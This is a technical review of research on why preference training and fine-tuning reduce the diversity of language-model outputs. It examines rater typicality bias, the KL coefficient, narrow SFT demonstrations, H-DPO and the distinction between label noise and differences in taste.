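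The sharpening exponent $\kappa$ is above 1 whenever raters favour typical text. Among equally good responses, the ideal policy is the reference model at a sequence-level temperature of $1/\kappa$. With $\omega = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 6.7. If the reference model generates one joke twice as often as another that is equally good, the ideal policy generates it 104 times as often, whereas with unbiased raters the ratio would stay at 2.

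Zhang and colleagues call this cause more fundamental than the algorithmic ones. But $\beta$ is still in the formula, and a large enough $\beta$ makes the bias harmless. The odds of two responses show how the two views fit together:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(1+\frac{\omega}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y_1)-r_{\mathrm{true}}(y_2)}{\beta}$$

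Setting $\omega$ to zero gives the equation behind the objective-based view, in which a small $\beta$ exaggerates differences in quality. When $\omega$ is positive, a small $\beta$ also exaggerates familiarity. The two views therefore differ more in their remedies than in their mathematics. Removing the bias from the data would bring $\kappa$ back to 1 but leave the exaggerated quality differences, while raising $\beta$ would reduce both effects. Slocum and colleagues' separate entropy weight $\alpha$ could also cancel the bias, because it changes the exponent on the reference model to $(\beta+\omega)/\alpha$, which equals 1 when $\alpha = \beta + \omega$.

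The single exponent also applies only when the base model is the reference model. Usually the reference model has already gone through SFT, and the ideal policy then multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\omega/\beta$. Raters' taste for familiar text would pull the policy towards text that is likely under the base model, even where SFT had made that text less likely.

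### Per-token weights and whole responses

The exponent of 6.7 rests on a mismatch of units. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\omega$ to the average log-probability per token, but the formula requires the log-probability of the whole response. The helpfulness ratings don't cause the mismatch, because they only decide which response wins, so $\omega$ is in log-odds, like a Bradley-Terry reward.

We can calculate the size of the mismatch from their results, which imply that one standard deviation in typicality is about 0.62 nats per token. Two 200-token responses that differ by this much have a total gap of 123 nats. If each nat added 0.57 to the log-odds, the odds that raters prefer the more typical response would be $e^{70}$ to one, but the regression estimates them at 1.42 to one.

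For responses of equal length, the exponent that matches the regression is

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{\omega}{\beta\,|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The table uses $\omega = 0.57$.

| Length of response | $\kappa$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | $\kappa$ at $\beta = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 6.7 | 58 |
| 10 tokens | 1.57 | 6.7 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.29 |

Suppose two 200-token stories are identical except for the hero's name, and the reference model uses one name twice as often as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy would use the more common name 2.04 times as often as the other. The measured bias is therefore far too weak to explain why so many heroes have the same name.

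The bias has more effect when whole responses differ in typicality. A difference of one standard deviation changes the reward by 0.35, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds by 33. But the same $\beta$ amplifies any 59% preference by this much, whatever its cause, as the objective-based view holds. The table's large exponents apply to very short answers, such as a single name or number. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weight to HelpSteer's responses to ordinary requests, and raters may judge one-word answers differently. Their regression is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't establish that the bias is the main cause of mode collapse.

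### Narrow demonstrations

Karouzos and colleagues attribute more of the loss of diversity to the demonstrations. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. Two lineages, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. Think's SFT uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT uses about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from a broader set of sources that includes several GPT models. Six other models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

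The comparison covered 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning, leaving out any reasoning before the final answer. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
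| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity occurred during SFT, before training used any preference pairs, so neither raters' tastes nor DPO's $\beta$ can have directly caused that part of the loss. If the two teachers give similar answers, a model that learns well from them will also give similar answers. The final Think model's losses were largest on TruthfulQA (79%) and PRISM (78%), a set of prompts about contested values.

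The −38 in the Instruct row compares Instruct after SFT with the base model, but Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model after SFT. That model had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's fine-tuning raised the figure to 62%. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one set of examples and increased it with another, which is the study's best evidence that the demonstrations matter. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise found that SFT can move a model's diversity towards that of the target data from either direction.

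However, quality often fell as variety returned. After SFT, Think scored 92% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and Instruct scored 73%. On Alpaca, a set of general requests, a judge preferred Think to the base model 84% of the time and preferred Instruct to the base model 49% of the time. Some of the recovered variety may therefore have come from worse answers.

The importance of the demonstrations could also explain why results conflict over which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a finding by Liu that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it, and that after alignment, 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions get answers with essentially one meaning. Instruct shows a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, where its diversity score fell from 0.353 in the base model to 0.327 after SFT and 0.158 after DPO. Think's score had already fallen to 0.119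 after SFT. A researcher who studied only Instruct would therefore attribute most of the loss to DPO, while one who studied only Think would attribute it to SFT.

DPO also had a stronger relative effect on Instruct, removing 37% of the diversity that remained after SFT, compared with 11% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because Think had little diversity left after SFT. These percentages are averages, and diversity rose in some cases. On GSM8K, for example, DPO raised Instruct's diversity score from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078.

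### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Karouzos and colleagues describe RL-Zero as having no KL penalty, so a pull towards the base model can't explain why it kept 93% of the diversity. A simpler explanation is that training barely changed the model on many tasks. RL-Zero's accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, against 56% for the base model, and the judge preferred its stories to the base model's about half the time.

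One RL-Zero variant is harder to explain this way. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the diversity score for all its outputs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. A third of its programs still failed, and failed programs add variety. Still, the result shows that a large gain in ability need not reduce overall diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can restore some of the variety that earlier stages removed, but their results offer little support for this. They did not compare it with a run that had a penalty, and this stage raised average diversity slightly in Think and lowered it slightly in Instruct.

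### Turning off the reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers and Instruct doesn't, so output format might explain some of the difference between them. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by giving Think an empty reasoning section, which made it answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task at any stage, and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights.

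Their detailed results support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. The table compares the final Think model with and without reasoning.

| Task | Base model's diversity | Think | Think without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Reddit posts (summaries) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |

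Turning off the reasoning restored most of the lost diversity on Reddit posts, but it also made the summaries much worse. The share of Think's summaries that a judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 38% to 13% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for news articles. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of poor summaries. Karouzos and colleagues also note that Think wasn't trained to answer without reasoning, so the test can't show how varied a model trained without reasoning would be.

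### Removing errors and narrowing good answers

When a model makes fewer mistakes, its answers become less varied overall, even if its correct answers differ from each other as much as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones, on six tasks with automatic checks. If diversity falls as much among the correct answers as among all 16, the correct answers have become more alike. The model has mainly stopped giving wrong answers if diversity falls in the full set but not among the correct ones.

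They attribute less than 10% of the loss of diversity to narrowing on HumanEval, 38% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, the instruction-following test. The averages in their appendix imply higher shares for some tasks. On MBPP, diversity fell by 0.202 among all of Think's answers and by 0.132, or 65% as much, among the correct ones. The same calculation gives about 70% for Think in mathematics. They may have averaged over prompts differently, but the figures for individual tasks are clearly less certain than they look.

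The calculation also compares the models on different sets of problems. It includes a model's answers to a problem only if at least two are correct, so the base model's figure comes mostly from problems that are easy for it. Easy problems may allow fewer distinct approaches, which would make the base model's correct answers look less varied than on the full set and cause the calculation to underestimate the narrowing.

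The narrowing limits what a user gains from sampling repeatedly. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement, and its errors were too consistent for a vote to correct many of them.

### What the Olmo 3 comparison leaves open

Think and Instruct differ in more than the number of teachers. Instruct's examples include function calls and leave out reasoning, and its preference pairs come partly from other sources. Because Instruct started from a Think model, no model in the study learned from the broad examples alone. A cleaner experiment would train several copies of the base model on the same prompts and vary only the number of teachers that wrote the answers.

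The two lineages also ended with nearly the same diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but perhaps not its final level. They suggest that raising that level may require changing the objective. They thus accept much of the objective-based view, though two lineages from one family are too few to show that a common floor exists.

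Demonstrations from other language models also depend on the objectives used to train those models. DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models were trained with reinforcement learning. If that made their answers less diverse, a student model can inherit the loss of diversity through SFT without being trained on the same objective.

### The same stages in OLMo 2

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured diversity at each stage of OLMo 2, the previous generation of the Olmo family. They used a separate base model to predict the responses. If ten responses are similar, this model can predict the tenth much better when given the other nine. The score is how unpredictable the last response is given the others, multiplied by a measure of coherence so that random text doesn't count as diverse.

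They sampled ten responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 and scored two sets of prompts, one of general requests and one from NoveltyBench, a diversity benchmark.

| Stage | General requests | NoveltyBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the total fall on the general requests and a little under two-thirds on NoveltyBench, and DPO accounts for most of the rest. Khoriaty and colleagues report that the drop from SFT to DPO is statistically significant on both sets, although their table gives a *p*-value of 1.0 for the general requests. That value is almost certainly an error, because the average drop is two-thirds of a standard deviation across 150 prompts.

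The result fits the view that much of the loss of diversity happens before preference training, but it doesn't show that narrow demonstrations cause that loss. The base model received plain prompts, while the later models received prompts in a chat format. A base model may continue a request with more questions or a forum thread, while a fine-tuned model has learned to answer it. Some of the drop in diversity at SFT must come from this shift from continuing text to answering requests, which any set of demonstrations would produce.

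### Where the favoured answers come from

If models simply copied their data, their most frequent answers should be common in it. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tested this with 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The prompts asked only for a story. At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and about half the stories featured a lighthouse.

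"Elias" appeared about 2,400 times per million words in these stories, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels, 4 in the fiction from Olmo 3's pretraining data and 53 in the fiction from its post-training data. Only 3.8% of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Imitation alone would therefore produce these words far less often.

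The rising shares suggest that preference training amplifies the pattern, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected responses mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't train the model to favour lighthouses. The typicality theory could still be right, because a word that is rare in novels can be likely when a model is asked to write a short story with no further instructions.

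The favourites may thus come from a particular context within the base model. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied this with 15 tasks such as picking a random digit or rolling a die. They used OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, started the models' answers with each of 100 phrases, from "The number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each phrase.

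The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrase. For example, the most common digit might be 7 with one phrase and 1 with another. After SFT, the answers followed roughly the same distribution whatever the phrase. That distribution closely resembled one that the base model had already produced for one of the phrases, and Samanta and colleagues compare it to the seed around which a crystal forms. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto that distribution's most likely answers. By the end, the probability on those answers was 1.43 times the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tülu 3.

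On this account, SFT selects one of the base model's many habits, and later training strengthens it. However, Samanta and colleagues identified each seed by searching the 100 base distributions for the one closest to the fine-tuned model's, so some resemblance was likely. Predicting the seed before fine-tuning would be a stronger test. They also found no seeds for open-ended tasks such as naming a colour, and for random numbers from 1 to 500, later training did not concentrate probability as expected.

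A seed from one model family also predicted the other family's answers after SFT. Samanta and colleagues take this as a sign that the seed depends more on the task and the data than on the model. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 with much the same post-training recipe, so similar demonstrations could have produced the same tendency in both models.

No digit is a better random choice than another, so with unbiased raters the ideal policy would keep the reference model's proportions at any $\beta$. Differences in quality therefore can't explain why the favourites later gained probability. Raters' preference for typical text could explain it, since the sharpening exponent is largest for answers of one or two tokens. Training that overshoots its target could also explain it, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. Retraining the same SFT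 model on preference pairs matched for typicality would help distinguish these explanations.

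## The view that most of the sharpening is useful

On another view, narrowing the policy is much of what preference training is for, although the explanations based on the objective and on the data treat it as a fault. A base model spreads its probability over good answers, mediocre answers and mistakes. Most users ask a question once and read one reply, so they benefit when training moves probability from the worse answers to the best one, and they would not have seen the variety that this removes.

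Several results fit this view. Karouzos and colleagues found that wrong programs accounted for nearly all of the lost diversity on HumanEval. In Slocum and colleagues' mathematics tests, plain DPO beat methods that produced more varied output when each model had only one attempt. People also sharpen models further after training by lowering the sampling temperature. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that language models often do better at a temperature such as 0.6 than at 1, the training temperature.

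### Noisy labels and majority votes

A low KL coefficient can filter out some of the raters' mistakes because it works like a majority vote. Suppose one of two responses is really better, each rater independently picks it with the same probability, and the reference model finds the two equally likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy then favours the better response as strongly as Bayes' rule would if ten out of ten raters had chosen it.

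The 37% disagreement rate that Slocum and colleagues cite for HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic's paper on the dataset, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It measures how often Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers who labelled the data, not how often crowdworkers disagreed with one another. The researchers called the agreement poor compared with similar projects. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for instance, labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The predictions of Anthropic's largest preference model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers' choices did. Pooling many labels therefore seems to have removed some noise, although the comparison used only about 320 examples.

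*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested pooling directly. Single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. But this gain would appear even if nobody had made a mistake. If 80% of people prefer one summary and 20% sincerely prefer the other, two people agree 68% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 74% of the time. These percentages would be the same if the 20% had chosen carelessly.

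In the same project, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time in general, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This is better evidence of noise, because discussion can expose an overlooked error but is less likely to change a settled taste. However, colleagues may also defer to one another.

Even where disagreement is noise, a majority vote removes only the mistakes that raters make independently. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. If most raters share a mistake like this, a low $\beta$ amplifies it.

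Noise in the ratings can also change the majority verdict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

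### H-DPO: sharpening on purpose

Omura and colleagues built a training method, H-DPO, around the idea that DPO doesn't sharpen enough. They fitted a single bell curve to a reference distribution with two peaks by minimising reverse KL. The best-fitting curve was wide and covered both peaks and the improbable valley between them, even though reverse KL has a reputation for picking one peak. When they gave entropy less weight, the curve settled on one peak. They worry that a language model could likewise produce text from the valleys. The analogy is loose, because a language model, unlike a bell curve, can have many peaks at once.

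H-DPO multiplies the policy's log-probabilities in the DPO loss by a number $a$, so $a = 1$ gives DPO. This is the same loss as in Soft Preference Learning (SPL), with $a$ equal to the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. But Slocum and colleagues set the ratio above 1 to flatten the policy, while H-DPO sets it below 1 to sharpen it. At $a = 0.9$, the ideal policy is DPO's ideal policy raised to the power 1.11 and renormalised.

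Writing the loss with the log-ratio gap shows how the sharpening works:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{H\text{-}DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(a\beta\Delta - (1-a)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

This is DPO with a slightly lower coefficient and a margin that differs from pair to pair. The margin is positive when the reference model favours the preferred response, so training has to widen the gap further, and negative when it favours the rejected response, so a smaller gap is enough. The loss therefore strengthens preferences that the reference model already had.

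Omura and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three random seeds per setting. The table gives average scores in percent, with entropy measured at a sampling temperature of 1. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| $a$ | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
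| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

A little extra sharpening slightly improved the scores on all four tests. The HumanEval gain is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, while the GSM8K gain is about as large as that variation. At $a = 0.8$, the HumanEval score fell below the DPO score.

More surprisingly, when Omura and colleagues varied the sampling temperature on MMLU-Pro, the models trained to be sharper had higher entropy at any given score. They tolerated high temperatures better, so users could get more varied answers without losing accuracy. On GSM8K, a lower $a$ also generally raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On HumanEval, a lower $a$ made almost no difference at large $k$, and a flatter model ($a = 1.1$) did better with more than 100 samples.

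This seems to conflict with the SPL experiments, in which a ratio above 1 raised the success rate on GSM8K when the model had many attempts. But SPL's advantage was confined to the hard problems, while Omura and colleagues report results for the whole test. The KL coefficients probably differed too. The SPL runs used $\beta = 0.1$, while H-DPO kept the settings of Zephyr, an earlier open model, for which Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) give $\beta = 0.01$ in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*.

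Later methods have used the same adjustment to flatten the policy. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the reference model an exponent below 1, so that rare correct solutions gain more than common ones. The paper presents this as a way to counteract a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in standard RLHF. But the ideal RLHF policy keeps equally good answers in their reference proportions, so the method makes most sense as a correction for training that makes the policy sharper than this ideal.

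Pan and colleagues look for the policy with the highest entropy among those that earn at least as much reward as RLHF's. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, both versions of their method gave more varied answers than the standard method for all four models they trained, and they report no loss of quality. In the same tests, SPL had the lowest diversity of any method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its quality fell below the starting model's on two of the four models. Yet one of Pan and colleagues' two losses is algebraically identical to SPL's, with $\alpha = 0.014$ and $\beta = 0.01$. The different results must therefore come from the coefficients or other training settings, so it is hard to conclude from these papers that either sharpening or flattening is better in general.

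### A lower beta and a higher rating

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report evidence in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that weaker regularisation improves single answers. They trained Qwen3 models to write short stories with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories for each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. In an experiment published in October 2026, they tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002. A separate 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge then rated the policies by comparing their stories.

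The peak gold rating rose from 357 Elo at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1122 at $\beta = 0.002$. On the Elo scale, a lead of 765 points corresponds to winning about 99% of comparisons. The rating didn't rise with every reduction in $\beta$, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The highest rating came at the lowest value tested, so the best $\beta$ may be lower still.

The gold judge is an imperfect substitute for human readers. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79% of such votes on new pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked its judgments of the policies' own stories against those of human readers. The smaller judge that guided training had been trained on the gold judge's labels, so the policies were trained to satisfy a judge similar to the one that scored them. There was also only one run at each value of $\beta$. The runs stopped at step 260, where the $\beta =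 0.1$ policy reached 378 Elo, above its earlier peak. It may still have been improving, in which case part of the difference reflects the speed of learning and would shrink with longer training.

Raychev and colleagues didn't measure diversity at the different values of $\beta$, so the sweep can't show how much variety was lost as ratings rose. But they did examine stories from a separate run, in which the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, and 94% of the stories at the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time can't detect this repetition across prompts.

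### Models that are too varied

If some models are more varied than people are, then narrowing them could bring them closer to human behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) tests for this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{target})}$$

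A collision ratio $R$ above 1 means that the model's answers repeat more often than the target population's do, which is mode collapse. A ratio below 1 means over-dispersion, or too much variety. In the imagined survey on income inequality, 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people choose the four policies, so two random people give the same answer 37.5% of the time. A model that picks the most popular policy 99% of the time has a ratio of 2.6, and one that picks all four equally often has a ratio of 0.67.

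Two programs are almost never identical, so for code the study replaces exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1. It converts each program to a syntax tree, which ignores comments and variable names, and counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The target was a collection of human solutions that had passed their problem's tests. Before any further fine-tuning, the median ratio for four small instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were too varied and both Gemma models too narrow. On opinion surveys, three of the four models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1.

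So even models that have learned to follow instructions can be over-dispersed. The coding result may partly reflect mistakes, because the human programs were all correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Removing failed programs might reduce the excess variety, as expected if sharpening is useful. But the study's remedy was supervised fine-tuning on human answers, and sharpening would have made the Gemma models worse.

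A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a model matches its target. If 70% of people choose tea and 30% choose coffee, a model that chooses tea 30% of the time and coffee 70% of the time has exactly the right amount of variety but misrepresents which drink most people prefer.

### When disagreement is a matter of taste

The argument from noise assumes that one response is better for everyone. Suppose instead that raters split 75/25 because a quarter of people really prefer the other response. The table shows the share of users who get a response that suits them at least once under two policies: a proportional one, which gives each response as often as raters chose it, and a sharpened one, which always gives the majority's favourite.

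| Reason for the 25% | Policy | One answer | Two answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes | Proportional | 75% | 94% |
| Mistakes | Sharpened | 100% | 100% |
| Taste | Proportional | 63% | 81% |
| Taste | Sharpened | 75% | 75% |

When users get only one answer, the sharpened policy does better even if the disagreement is about taste, because without information about a user, the best guess is that they are in the majority. This is a stronger argument for sharpening than the one from noise, but it fails once users can ask again, since the sharpened policy's second answer is of no use to them. The sharpened policy also leaves out the same quarter of people every time, whereas a proportional policy spreads its misses over everyone. H-DPO's benchmark scores and the gold ratings of stories mostly measure the value of a single answer, so they don't show how useful a second or tenth would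 be.

Much of the disagreement in real datasets does look like taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found opposing preferences in 39% and 24% of pairs in two datasets with several human labels per pair. They read samples of these pairs and judged the likely reasons themselves, without asking the raters. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. However, raters can still label carelessly when two responses differ in length.

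They also found that standard reward models assign similar reward gaps to pairs on which raters disagree and pairs on which they agree, even when trained on every individual label. With a low $\beta$, the language model then almost always chooses one style, even where raters were divided. This can affect some groups more than others. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting on labels can under-represent particular social groups.

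### How to tell noise from taste

The most direct way to tell noise from taste is to show the same raters the same pairs again some weeks later. If a pair splits 75/25, two different raters agree on it 62.5% of the time. A rater who judges the pair twice will also agree with their own earlier choice 62.5% of the time if the split is pure noise, and every time if it is pure taste. Real raters would fall somewhere between, and how often they agreed with themselves would show how much of the disagreement a majority vote should remove.

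Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in existing data and found them rare, because in most widely used preference datasets no rater sees the same item twice. PRISM, a set of conversations that people rated from 0 to 100, contains a few. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. But when the same person rated two nearly identical items, the scores were within 15 points of each other in about 80% of 683 pairs. Pure noise would be unlikely to produce that much consistency, but these are ratings of single responses, so they don't measure how often people repeat their choice between two responses.

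Ghafouri and colleagues recommend further checks, such as rewording an item, reversing the order of the responses, and testing whether a rater takes the same side on related items. A rater who keeps choosing the shorter answer across many prompts probably prefers short answers. These checks would not catch raters who understand the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent, and researchers would have to ask them what they meant.

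## Does a stronger KL penalty preserve diversity?

If the training objective reduces diversity, raising the KL coefficient should preserve more of it. If the preference data is the cause, a larger $\beta$ should help less. It would weaken the effect of raters' preference for familiar text, but it can't restore variety that the reference model already lost in supervised fine-tuning. In RLVR, changing $\beta$ should not affect the balance among correct answers, because the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions. Training without a penalty need not reduce diversity much either, since the RL-Zero models had none and kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

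### What happens when researchers change the coefficient

Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) is an early study of the question. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites it as showing that the KL setting heavily influences the balance between diversity and alignment quality. The later paper compares coefficients of 0.05 and 0.075, and reports that raising the coefficient increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training. Because the two coefficients are so close, the comparison provides little evidence about the rest of the range.

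Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, measured the variety of correct answers directly, though in a very small model. They trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a random graph of 100 nodes, drew 100 samples for each pair of endpoints, and counted the distinct correct routes. Without a KL penalty, the count kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, until only one route per pair remained. Larger KL coefficients preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy.

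The evidence is less clear in full-sized models. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a set of problems that require SQL database queries. They tested it on Bird, on a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and neither used a penalty here. The mathematics column averages six tests that allowed between 8 and 64 attempts per problem.

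| Training | Bird, 1 answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, 1 answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

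The usual reverse-KL penalty prevented some of the loss in pass@16 on Bird. On Spider it did no better than GRPO without a penalty, and on mathematics it did worse. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the penalty lowered Llama's average pass@k from 51.8% to 49.6% and left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's almost unchanged. They used a coefficient of 0.01 because, with values above 0.02, the model learned Bird no better than it did with DAPO.

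Two studies of longer training found that a larger coefficient mainly delays the decline in performance. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised GRPO's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.04. Accuracy collapsed later but was also substantially lower. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score peaked on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Training then continued from that checkpoint, which also served as the reference model, with coefficients from 0.001 to 1. Up to 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1, the score held steady but stopped improving.

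These two sweeps measured accuracy, and a collapse in accuracy isn't necessarily a collapse in diversity. In Lu and colleagues' runs, accuracy collapses often came with sharp spikes in entropy, which suggests that the model was becoming erratic rather than repetitive.

*ARMOR* offers indirect evidence about diversity. Raising $\beta$ greatly reduced the reverse KL divergence, but the forward KL divergence fell much more slowly. *ARMOR* concludes that the policy had dropped many of the reference model's solutions. That is possible, but forward KL also rises when a model stops making mistakes. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and the policy is right 99.9% of the time, with its correct answers in the same proportions as before. Reverse KL is then 0.69 and forward KL is 2.76, even though the correct answers are as diverse as they were. A forward KL computed over correct answers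 alone would be better evidence.

A high KL coefficient doesn't always suppress variety. *UpSkill* (2026) trained models with a coefficient of 1 and a reward meant to diversify their responses, but no reward for correctness. For a Qwen model, pass@1 rose from 53.4% to 55.0% and pass@k from 86.0% to 90.0%. The penalty also prevented a collapse that was common in another model at $\beta = 0$.

### Three explanations for the effect of beta

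Several theories explain why $\beta$ might matter even when correct answers earn equal rewards. The ideal policy is roughly the same in each, but they give different reasons why training doesn't reach it.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to chance. Suppose a model can solve a problem by algebra or by coordinates, and both methods always work. Each time the model samples a method and earns a reward, that method becomes more likely. If the split starts at 50/50, a single update with a step size of 1 moves it to 73/27 in favour of the sampled method. The expected change in the log-odds is zero, but random changes accumulate and, on average, move the model further from an even split. This continues even when every answer is right.

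With a KL penalty, Wang and colleagues show that at a stable point each next step $k$ satisfies

$$q(k) \propto q_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(k)}{\beta}\right)$$

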